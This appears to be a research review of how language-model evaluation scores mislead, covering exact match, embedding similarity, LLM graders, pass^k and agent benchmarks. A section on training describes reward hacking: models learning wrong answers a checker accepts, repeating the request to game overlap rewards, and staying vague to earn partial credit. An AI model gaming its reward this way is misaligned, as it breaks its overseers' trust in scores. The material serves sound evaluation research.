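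For the two exam collections, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the probability of the correct option. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25. A model can improve that far by becoming less confident, without knowing anything about the questions.

This is good evidence that some abilities start late, but weaker evidence about exact match, because Du and colleagues used exact match for the mathematics problems and did not repeat that test with a continuous score. Performance also climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

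Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a reason for the flat stretch. They gave MMLU to 56 models and grouped its questions by difficulty, using a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option. As models grew, they at first got worse on the hard questions and better on the easy ones, so the average hardly moved. Performance on the easy questions then dipped before starting a lasting rise, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. On one hard question, about where heat "doesn't flow from", small models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", the lowest probability, apparently because they overlooked the negation. The average MMLU score still rose sharply under this continuous measure, as did the average on a set of arithmetic questions,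 but the average on questions in Persian rose smoothly.

Chance differences between training runs can also make a curve look sudden. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues (not the team behind *Structure-BiEval*), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but training only one model per size could show a jump. In a related experiment with Qwen models, the split remained even with a continuous score.

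According to the same survey, however, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 on the other six. Pooling so many models could hide jumps within a single model family, but the result suggests that jumps are not the usual pattern.

Recent work mostly takes a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such case, in which several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. Neither finding shows that a jump seen only under exact match is real. For such jumps, *From Approximation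 to Emergence* (2026) recommends switching to a continuous score where possible, separating questions by difficulty, and varying the prompts before claiming emergence.

### One digit away and 7,000 off

Token edit distance can make progress look smooth because it gives partial credit to wrong answers that share tokens with the correct one. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. By contrast, if the correct answer is 2000, an answer of 1999 has all four digits wrong but is off by only 1. Neither wrong answer is useful to someone who needs the exact total, and a score based on the numerical difference would better suit someone who needs an estimate.

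Wu and Lo found a similar problem with a BIG-Bench task in which models recover a word from its scrambled letters. As models grew, exact match stayed low and then jumped, while token edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. Edit distance was only weakly related to exact match and barely distinguished easy words from hard ones. Wu and Lo also tried a score that compares the meanings of the output and the correct answer, and gives 0 if the output contains a character that isn't in the answer. This score separated easy words from hard ones but also predicted exact match poorly. Wei and colleagues had left this task out of their comparison of scores because they considered exact match the only sensible score for it.

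A jump in exact match can therefore be real for users even if the model improved smoothly. In the five-token example, a model that gets 80% of tokens right gives a wrong answer two times out of three, while one that gets 99% right is wrong one time in 20. A calculator with the first error rate would be useless, while one with the second would be nearly reliable. For a draft that someone will correct, the number of wrong tokens may matter more than an exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the best score depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's own judgements have a threshold.

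### Forecasting from small models

If exact match is zero for every small model a developer can test, there is no trend to extrapolate to larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect continuous scores to give better forecasts, and advise anyone who prefers exact match to use a large test set.

Wu and Lo tried to forecast jumps in accuracy using only models smaller than those where the jumps began. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions under their continuous score, averaged the two, and converted the result to accuracy. This predicted the rise on MMLU, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. But they knew where the rise began, and chose the shapes of their curves to suit the pattern they had already seen. More flexible curves often forecast badly. The method also needs a continuous score that tracks the score people care about, and they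 did not find one for the scrambled words.

Developers often only need to know which of two options will do better at full size. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can predict this by training models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of collections, the study checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. Rankings based on models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of eight methods that extrapolated a curve through several sizes did better for the same amount of computation.

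Continuous scores helped most in the experiments that used the least computation. With scores based on the probability of the answer, results from the small models identified the right collection more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests. This took 0.01% of the computation needed for the large models. The gain varied by task, and some benchmarks were hard to predict at any size.

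One of the scores that worked well adds up the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong. This sum doesn't show whether a model would choose the right option, so it is unsuitable for judging answers. It can still help pick training data, probably because a model that gives every plausible option a higher probability has learned more about that kind of text. Magnusson and colleagues judged the large models by ordinary accuracy and used the continuous scores only to predict it. Their largest models are very small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the most capable models.

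### Separating models in small tests

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) explain why some benchmarks support better decisions. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few saved versions during training. Both are divided by the mean score. If models average 40% and range from 38% to 42%, the signal is 0.1. If one model's score has a standard deviation of half a point, the noise is 0.0125 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 8. With a standard deviation of two points, the ratio falls to 2, and a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better.

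Across benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models' results led to the right choice of training data. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. The ratio is a better test than the comparison of variances in *Structure-BiEval* because it also accounts for noise. Noise also limits forecasts of a large model's score, because a forecast's error can't reliably be smaller than the noise in the score. Heineman and colleagues found that replacing accuracy with a continuous score based on the probability of the correct text generally improved both the choice of training data and the forecasts.

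Under the five-token formula, a finer score should help much more when models fail most questions than when they pass most of them. Suppose two weak models get 50% and 55% of tokens right. Their exact-match scores are 3.1% and 5.0%, and it takes about 860 questions for that gap to reach two standard errors. With the share of correct tokens as the score, it takes only about 160. For two strong models that get 90% and 95% of tokens right, it takes about 50 questions with exact match and about 44 with the token share. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster within answers, counting tokens helps less.

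## How do similarity scores and language-model graders go wrong?

Text-similarity scores go wrong mostly because they reward similar wording. An answer that reverses the reference's meaning with one word can score higher than a faithful rewording. Language-model graders handle meaning much better, but their scores depend on how the grading instructions are worded, what the grader learned in training, and any gaps in the reference answer. Averaging over many outputs hides both kinds of error, and a model trained to raise a flawed score can learn to exploit the flaw.

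### One word apart, opposite in meaning

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between the drug-trial instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and a reversed version that begins with "Administer". Reversing a sentence usually means changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In the paper's test sentences, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two sentences was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

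Frias took the example from a test of software that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. The software flags a rewrite if its similarity to the original is below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, because the lowest of them scored 0.832. Faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two ranges overlap and a stricter threshold would not have helped much. Even with the threshold tuned on the test sentences, the software's accuracy on good rewrites and its accuracy on bad ones averaged at most 0.58, and guessing would average 0.5. The software did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities.

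Similarity scores can miss a reversal of meaning even more easily in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about research grants, each more than 40 words long, that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

Embeddings may still contain some information about negation despite these results. When Frias compared reversals and rewordings that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the rewording higher 79% to 90% of the time. But evaluators can't control how many words an answer shares with its reference.

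### Numbers and names

Physical quantities make a good test of similarity scores because the true distances between them are known. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Two widely used models that they examine in detail place "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5". Across all 24 models, similarity scores ranked pairs of measurements correctly 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Larger and newer models were not clearly better.

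Cross-encoders, which process both answers together, can also score a pair of numbers differently depending on their order. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that one gave "11" and "eleven" a similarity of 0.09 in that order and 0.89 in the reverse order. Swapping the output and the reference would therefore reverse the verdict.

Names can make similarity scores too high or too low. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, point out that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, although swapping them changes an answer completely. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus's cross-encoder gave very low scores to some correct answers, and the largest group of these involved names and aliases. They trained a bi-encoder on about 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures, but this raised its rank correlation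 with human labels only from 0.21 to 0.25 on answers to Google queries that shared no words with the reference.

Checking such details separately is safer. Software can convert "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" to the same unit and compare the numbers, look up names in a list of aliases, and use similarity only for the remaining text. *From Text to Voice* does something similar for tool calls. Negation can also have its own check. Frias notes that medical-records software has used dedicated negation rules since 2001.

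### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Training usually pulls the vectors of similar texts together and pushes those of dissimilar texts apart. Nothing in this process ties a similarity of 0.8 to a particular degree of agreement, so the same number can mean different things under different models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares three embedding models on short medical phrases:

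| Pair | Meaning | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | Opposite | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | Opposite | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Stage II cancer / Stage 2 cancer | Same | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

A threshold of 0.9 would classify all three pairs correctly for the first two models. No threshold would work for the third model, because it scores both opposite pairs higher than the equivalent pair. All its scores also lie between 0.92 and 0.97, so an average similarity of 0.94 would be almost no evidence of whether the answers were right.

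Software often ships with a fixed threshold anyway. The answer evaluator in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building applications with language models, by default accepts answers with a similarity of at least 0.8. On Frias's sentence pairs, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding setup. The share of right answers it accepted was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher.

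Calibration on labelled examples is one remedy, but the result may not carry over to new texts. Frias fitted a rule based on both the similarity and the number of shared words. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the texts used to develop it and 0.53 on texts written separately. Opitz and Michail used regression to reweight the dimensions of the vectors to match true distances, which raised the average rank correlation only from 0.33 to 0.36. Frias's test sets are small, with 80 sentence pairs in the main one, so the exact figures are uncertain. Evaluators should still calibrate, but they should use outputs like those they plan to score and then test the threshold on a separate batch.

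### Rephrasing the grading instructions

A language-model grader's marks can change when someone rewords the grading prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 12 datasets, using five wordings of each grading prompt. For example, one wording has the model judge whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend".

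When the researchers ran the same prompt five times at almost zero randomness, the grades had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters). Across the five wordings of the instructions, kappa fell to 0.24, although the paper's breakdown by task averages 0.40. Ten people who followed the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, and annotators rated the prompts' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Subasic and colleagues also cite an average embedding similarity of 0.93 between the prompts, but sentences with opposite meanings can score that high. People gave fairly consistent grades despite the same differences in wording, which is better evidence of equivalence.

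Graders were more stable when checking an answer against a reference than when rating a conversation, but results varied greatly between graders. For correctness on a five-point scale, kappa was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. The ranking of four models on SQuAD questions also changed with the wording, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. Each ranking used only 100 questions, so models with similar scores could easily swap places.

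One remedy is to grade with all five wordings and keep a grade only if more than half of them agree on it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the average of the five grades. But the rule drops the cases without a majority, which are probably the hardest. On scales with more than two grades, 41% of cases had no majority. When the researchers kept those cases and used their average grade, the correlation was 0.61 on the first dataset, but on the other two it was slightly lower than when they averaged the grades in every case.

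### Too lenient or too strict

How lenient graders are depends largely on whether they have a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites work showing that graders without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit. The paper's own test used 384 short answers, mostly from chat models, that annotators had fact-checked. The table shows each method's average score for wrong answers and how far its average score for correct answers fell short of 1.

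| Method | Score for wrong answers | Shortfall on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Language-model grader, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Language-model grader, five points | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The two language-model graders were given the reference answers and were stricter than the annotators. BEM, the classifier trained on human ratings of SQuAD answers, was much too lenient, perhaps because chat models write longer answers than those in its training data. FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own method, which also consults outside evidence.

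*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about legislation. A language-model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It accepted only 3% of the answers that people rejected, but it rejected 15% of those that people accepted, often because an answer was correct but not specific enough.

The instructions can also make a grader lenient. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to mark an answer incorrect only if it matched a listed wrong answer or contradicted the right one. Taken literally, this makes an evasive answer correct. GPT-4o agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of answers and with another on 86.0%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 95.7%.

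### Longer answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. It also warns that graders may favour answers with citations, even invented ones. In short-answer tests, extra length can help a model by giving it more guesses. For example, Ho and colleagues' grader accepted a list of five occupations for "actor".

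A specific rule can limit this. Feng and colleagues' FactForm gives a base score of only 0.25 to an answer that offers several candidates without choosing one. The rule doesn't remove a general preference for longer answers, so evaluators should also check whether a grader's scores rise with length among answers that people rate equally.

### When the grader and the reference disagree

A language-model grader given a reference answer may still rely on its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to judge only by the reference. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A grader should then mark an answer naming Joyce John II as correct and one naming Buffon as wrong.

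On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones. Half of the answers matched their reference, so 49.8% is no better than guessing. GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters lost 49 points, but a version that reasons before answering lost only 14.

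Several findings suggest that the grader's own beliefs cause the problem. The loss nearly disappeared when the swapped reference matched those beliefs. It was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a grader probably has weaker beliefs. More forceful instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, though such reasoning helped when the wrong reference was plausible.

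If a reference is wrong, a grader that ignores it may help the user. But the score then no longer measures agreement with the reference, and it depends on which grader the evaluator picked. Ignoring the reference does harm when the reference is right and the grader is mistaken. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested graders that answer the question themselves before marking. These graders did better when their own answer was right and worse when it was wrong, because they could then penalise correct answers.

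Graders can also score correct answers too low when the references are incomplete. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that were factually correct but marked wrong in the original dataset. Graders that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

FactForm therefore accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise searches Wikipedia for evidence, using only the question as the query. This halved the shortfall on correct answers compared with the five-point grader. However, FactForm costs about four times as much per answer as a grader that uses only the references, and the yes-or-no grader was more accurate on answers that the original dataset marked correct. When a different language model filled in the form, FactForm's overall error was no lower than the other graders'.

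### Unstable middle grades

Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice on the same answers. Verdicts of correct or incorrect rarely changed, but labels such as "partial", "less specific" and "cannot judge" were the least repeatable. Most answers labelled "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving them out would distort the results. Similarly, when Subasic and colleagues reworded prompts, the grade from the original prompt matched the majority grade in 94.7% of cases on yes-or-no questions, but in only 44% on longer scales. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low for both, so yes-or-no verdicts were not reliably stable either.

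FactForm reduces the effect of grading mistakes by giving easily confused labels similar scores. When the evidence is inconclusive, a less specific answer gets 0.85 and a partial one 0.6, before a small adjustment. Confusing "correct" with "less specific" therefore changes the score by only 0.15. Feng and colleagues tried 729 other sets of values and found almost the same error each time. But they couldn't test whether 0.85 is the right credit for a vague answer, because the annotators marked answers only as correct or incorrect.

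Checklists of yes-or-no questions avoid middle grades and raise agreement between raters, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The paper also describes Trust or Escalate, which uses human-labelled examples to set how confident a grader must be for its grade to be accepted. Other remedies, described in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), are fine-tuning on human labels and statistical smoothing of the raw scores. Panels of smaller graders from different companies can reduce bias, but more capable models tend to make similar mistakes, and averaging their grades can't remove an error they share.

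### What an average of 0.7 can mean

Even with accurate marks, an average can describe very different systems. Each system in this invented example answers ten questions.

| System | Scores | Average | Fully correct | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Seven at 1, three at 0 | 0.70 | 7 | 3 |
| C | Ten at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Eight at 1, two at 0 | 0.80 | 8 | 2 |

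An editor who will correct every draft may prefer A to B, but someone who needs finished answers can use most of B's output and none of A's. C answers every question vaguely and earns FactForm's credit for less specific answers each time. Its average score is higher than D's, although D answers eight out of ten questions exactly. Exact match would score A and C at 0, B at 0.7 and D at 0.8.

A grader's average mark can also be accurate when its individual marks are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. In *BenGER* (2026), a language model graded solutions to German law problems, and its average mark was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. But its marks for whether the result was correct correlated with the reviewers' marks at only 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by language models.

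The best defence is to report the distribution of scores, including the share of outputs at each grade and the share too low to be useful. Reporting different kinds of question separately also helps. *Setoka* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants know their users at four levels, from single facts, such as a phone number, to personality traits. A set-up that queried the user's records directly scored 85, 27, 16 and 0 out of 100 on the four levels, and one that used a memory system called HippoRAG 2 scored 55, 33, 23 and 10. Their averages are close, at 32 and 30, but the first is far better on single facts and the second is better on the other three levels.

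Zeng and colleagues also report how often each system answered at all. The average answer rate rose from 72% at the easiest level to 93% at the hardest, while the average score fell from 37 to 7. The accuracy score counts a refusal as an error, so without the answer rate a reader couldn't tell a system that admits it lacks the evidence from one that guesses.

### Training a model to raise the score

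In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker gives each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in this reward while performance on the real goal falls.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates two kinds of checking error. The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards, and the false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If a model is right with probability q and the errors occur at random, its expected reward is

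q(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − q)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + q(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

With the rates from *Beyond Case Law*, 0.03 and 0.15, the average reward is 0.03 + 0.82q, where q is the share of answers that are right. A model that is right more often still receives more reward, so random errors only weaken the training signal. A model that is right 60% of the time would receive about 0.52, but if it learned to give a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepted 90% of the time, it could receive 0.90 without getting anything right. A checker's average error rate on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show how reliable it will be in training.

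*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based and language-model checkers for mathematics. The rule-based checkers often rejected correct answers, especially from stronger models. The language-model checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but more vulnerable to reward hacking, so rewards rose during training without a matching improvement in the model. Graders can even be made to accept answers with no content. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with such rewards, prefers rules wherever a program can check the task, because a learned reward is an approximation and a model can exploit its errors.

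Word overlap can be exploited too. Wang and colleagues tested a reward equal to the token F1 between the user's request and the response. A response that just repeats the request gets the maximum score. The problem appeared even without training. When they generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen response got worse on two of four benchmarks as the number of candidates grew.

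Partial credit can encourage vague answers. If a vague answer scores 0.85 out of 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model that is less than 85% sure of the precise answer scores higher on average by staying vague. Developers who train models on such a score should expect less specific answers.

Training with a graded reward can still work. Wang and colleagues' method has a small language model guess the request from the response, and rewards the overlap between the guess and the real request. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward and with a conventional language-model grader, then tested it on five separate benchmarks. The average score rose from 62.3 to 64.6–64.9 with their reward and to 63.5–64.1 with the grader. A finer reward also helps when a coarser one would give every answer to a question the same mark, which leaves the training method nothing to compare. *Optimistic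 Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that rewards based only on the final outcome stopped being informative within a few training steps.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules if they rarely accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and otherwise combining rules with a language model. It also found that checkers that only output a score were harder to exploit than those that write out a judgement. A developer can detect reward hacking by tracking a second measure that training doesn't use, as Wang and colleagues did with their benchmarks.

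A flawed score, including exact match, can do harm even if it is used only to choose settings and not to train the model. Feng and colleagues used the Brier score to compare rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. This score is the squared difference between the confidence and the answer's label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. For one correct answer, the model's confidence was 1.00 and the adjusted value was 0.72. Exact match wrongly labelled the answer 0, so the adjusted value scored better, with an error of 0.52 compared with 1.00 for the original. Under the human label, the original was better, with an error of 0 compared with 0.08.

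Exact match missed 42% of the correct answers in this test and accepted no wrong ones, so its errors all favoured lower confidence. If the system had shown only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the rules chosen using exact match would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

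## When is all-or-nothing scoring the right choice?

All-or-nothing scoring is the right choice when any single error makes the result useless and nobody checks it before it takes effect. A train ticket for the wrong day is a failed booking, even if the stations, the time and the passenger's name are correct. By contrast, if an assistant searching for restaurants misses that the user wanted outdoor seating, its suggestions are a little worse, and the user can repeat the request in the next message.

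Partial credit also overstates what users gain if they have to check the work. Suppose a form has ten fields, and a person needs 15 seconds to fill in a field and 10 seconds to check one. An assistant gets each field right 95% of the time, with independent errors, so about 60% of its forms are fully right. The user can't tell which ones, so they check all ten fields and refill one field in every two forms on average. This takes about 108 seconds per form instead of 150, or 28% less time. If the assistant got 99.9% of fields right, 99% of forms would be fully right, and many users could reasonably stop checking.

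An average over a whole service can hide the difference between searching and booking. On one car-rental service, Coca and colleagues found that their tracker succeeded 90% of the time when users looked for available cars, but only 26% when they reserved one. Its joint goal accuracy (JGA) for the whole service was 55%.

### Requiring every earlier state to be right

Coca and colleagues' stricter version of JGA, C-JGA, credits a turn only if the state is right at that turn and every earlier turn in the same task. A tracker that rebuilds the state each turn can drop a correct slot and recover it later. In a real conversation, the assistant might then ask for the dropped detail again, and C-JGA penalises this needless repetition. If a tracker's states over four turns are right, wrong, right and right, JGA is 75% and C-JGA is 25%.

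The stricter score, C-JGA, reverses one ranking. SDT-Seq, which learns from a sample conversation for each service, scored 82.7% on JGA to PyTOD's 82.2%, but 74.2% on C-JGA to PyTOD's 78.4%. PyTOD's score drops less because PyTOD adds to its earlier state instead of rebuilding it, so it rarely recovers from a mistake within a task. Coca and colleagues introduced both C-JGA and PyTOD, which benefits from it, and they leave tests with real users to later work.

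Requiring every state to be correct also hides what happens after the first mistake. *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options, tracked the state of 96 dialogues. In one set-up, Jev received the correct previous state at each turn, and in the other it received its own earlier prediction. It got every turn right in 33.3% of dialogues in both set-ups, but its final state was right in 68.8% of dialogues with the correct previous states and 61.5% with its own predictions.

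The all-turns score does not show this difference because the model has the same information in both set-ups until its first mistake, which fails the whole dialogue. Of the 64 dialogues that failed when Jev used its own states, 27 still ended in the right state. Lai and colleagues therefore advise also reporting accuracy on later states.

### Right choices that do not add up

The same study's main experiment, Choice2Seq, tested whether a model that can pick a correct answer can also build it piece by piece. It used 384 multiplication problems and 384 dictionary definitions, each with eight candidate answers of three to eight characters. The model picked a whole candidate in one run and chose one character at a time in a separate run, where each request showed it the problem, the candidates and the characters chosen so far.

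Jev picked the right product 97.1% of the time and the right word 99.5% of the time. Of the items it picked correctly, it built the correct answer for only 33.0% of the products and 2.1% of the words. The answers average 5.5 characters, so if errors were independent, a 33% success rate would mean roughly 82% of the digits were right. A developer who looked only at the digits might think the system nearly worked, even though two-thirds of its products were wrong.

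The failure comes from requesting each position separately, and it does not affect all sequences. Qwen3.5-27B got 94 of 96 products and 91 of 96 words right when it wrote each answer in one response, but only 14 products and 27 words with a separate request for each position. Jev's accuracy on words rose from 1.8% to 82.0% when the software offered only characters that continued one of the eight candidates. Jev also got nearly as many dialogue states right when it filled in one field at a time (420) as when it filled in all the fields in one request (429). Accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor substitute for checking the finished output.

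### Agents that carry out whole tasks

For agents that act through software, evaluators can check the finished result directly. In the benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced, a language model plays a customer who wants to return a water bottle, say, or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and changes records in a shop's or airline's database. Its reward is

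r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the required information, such as the amount of a refund. Otherwise each is 0.

Like execution accuracy for queries, this reward doesn't depend on how the agent got its result. It works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues reworded the customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to check. They concede that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee success. An agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's rules but still leaves the database in the correct state.

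One success may be luck, so Yao and colleagues also measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The benchmark averages this over its tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 0.75 for k = 1, 15/28 or 0.54 for k = 2, and 0 for k = 8. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect them to work every time.

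Strict scores, partial credit and repeated attempts can rank current models differently. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work. The table covers 25 tasks without further user instructions, and each model attempted each task eight times. Partial credit is the weighted share of requirements that an attempt meets, but it is 0 if the attempt fails a mandatory requirement.

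| Model | Mean score with partial credit | Fully correct attempts | Tasks correct in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 32% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 4% |

Gemini scores higher than Opus on partial credit because 28 of its 200 attempts were partly right, compared with four for Opus. Opus has more fully correct attempts and solved six tasks every time, while Gemini had no task that it solved every time. With only 25 tasks, the differences between the two models in the first two columns could be due to chance.

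Closeness is a bad guide, for example, in a task where the agent had to divide 40,000 dollars among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, it got the total right but overpaid one partner by 165 dollars and underpaid the other two. Every payment was within about 1% of the correct amount, so a score based on numerical closeness would have given these attempts nearly full marks.

### Strict checks that pass an agent for doing nothing

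All-or-nothing scoring can still be unreliable. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35%. In the tasks that the first agent passed, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. The same flaw affected 6% of the shop tasks. Seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited had scoring methods that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded.

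The check on the agent's replies can also miss errors, because it only looks for the expected text somewhere in the replies. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that passed despite telling a customer there were 12 T-shirts when there were 10.

Other strict checks reject good work. In a flight-booking task from τ-bench's successor, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but was marked as failing. On CORE-Bench, it first scored 42%. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic used a less restrictive agent set-up and fixed several faults, including a check that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

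Partial credit would not have solved the do-nothing problem. An idle agent would score even higher if it got credit for every record that correctly stayed the same. Similarly, a tracker that records nothing gets a slot accuracy of about 81% on MultiWOZ. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to accept every valid final state, check records that should not change, and avoid tasks that an agent can pass with a trivial change. They also recommend reporting baselines, and a do-nothing agent is an easy one to run.

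### Credit for milestones

Long tasks make all-or-nothing scores less informative for developers. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and gives partial credit through checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. Its predecessor's pass-or-fail rule gave a 0 both to an agent that made no progress and to one that missed only a final verification step. The new benchmark applies the checkpoints to the final state, so agents can complete the work in any order.

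The amount of partial credit depends on how designers divide the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) reports three partial scores alongside complete success. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with a single step and another with four steps, and an agent fails only one of the four. Complete success is 0, and the share of completed checkpoints is 0.5. The share of steps completed in each checkpoint, averaged across the two checkpoints, is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875, while the share of all steps completed is 0.8.

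Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, is better than one that fails immediately. This distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, but the customer gets no refund in either case.

Some partly correct work is worse than no work. In 27 of 32 attempts at one of Rupawalla's tasks, the models deducted processing fees from a customer's credits and then charged the same fees again. Milestone scoring therefore also needs a list of things that must not happen. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes two benchmarks with such checks. ToolSandbox combines milestones with forbidden events, and AppWorld tests for unintended changes.

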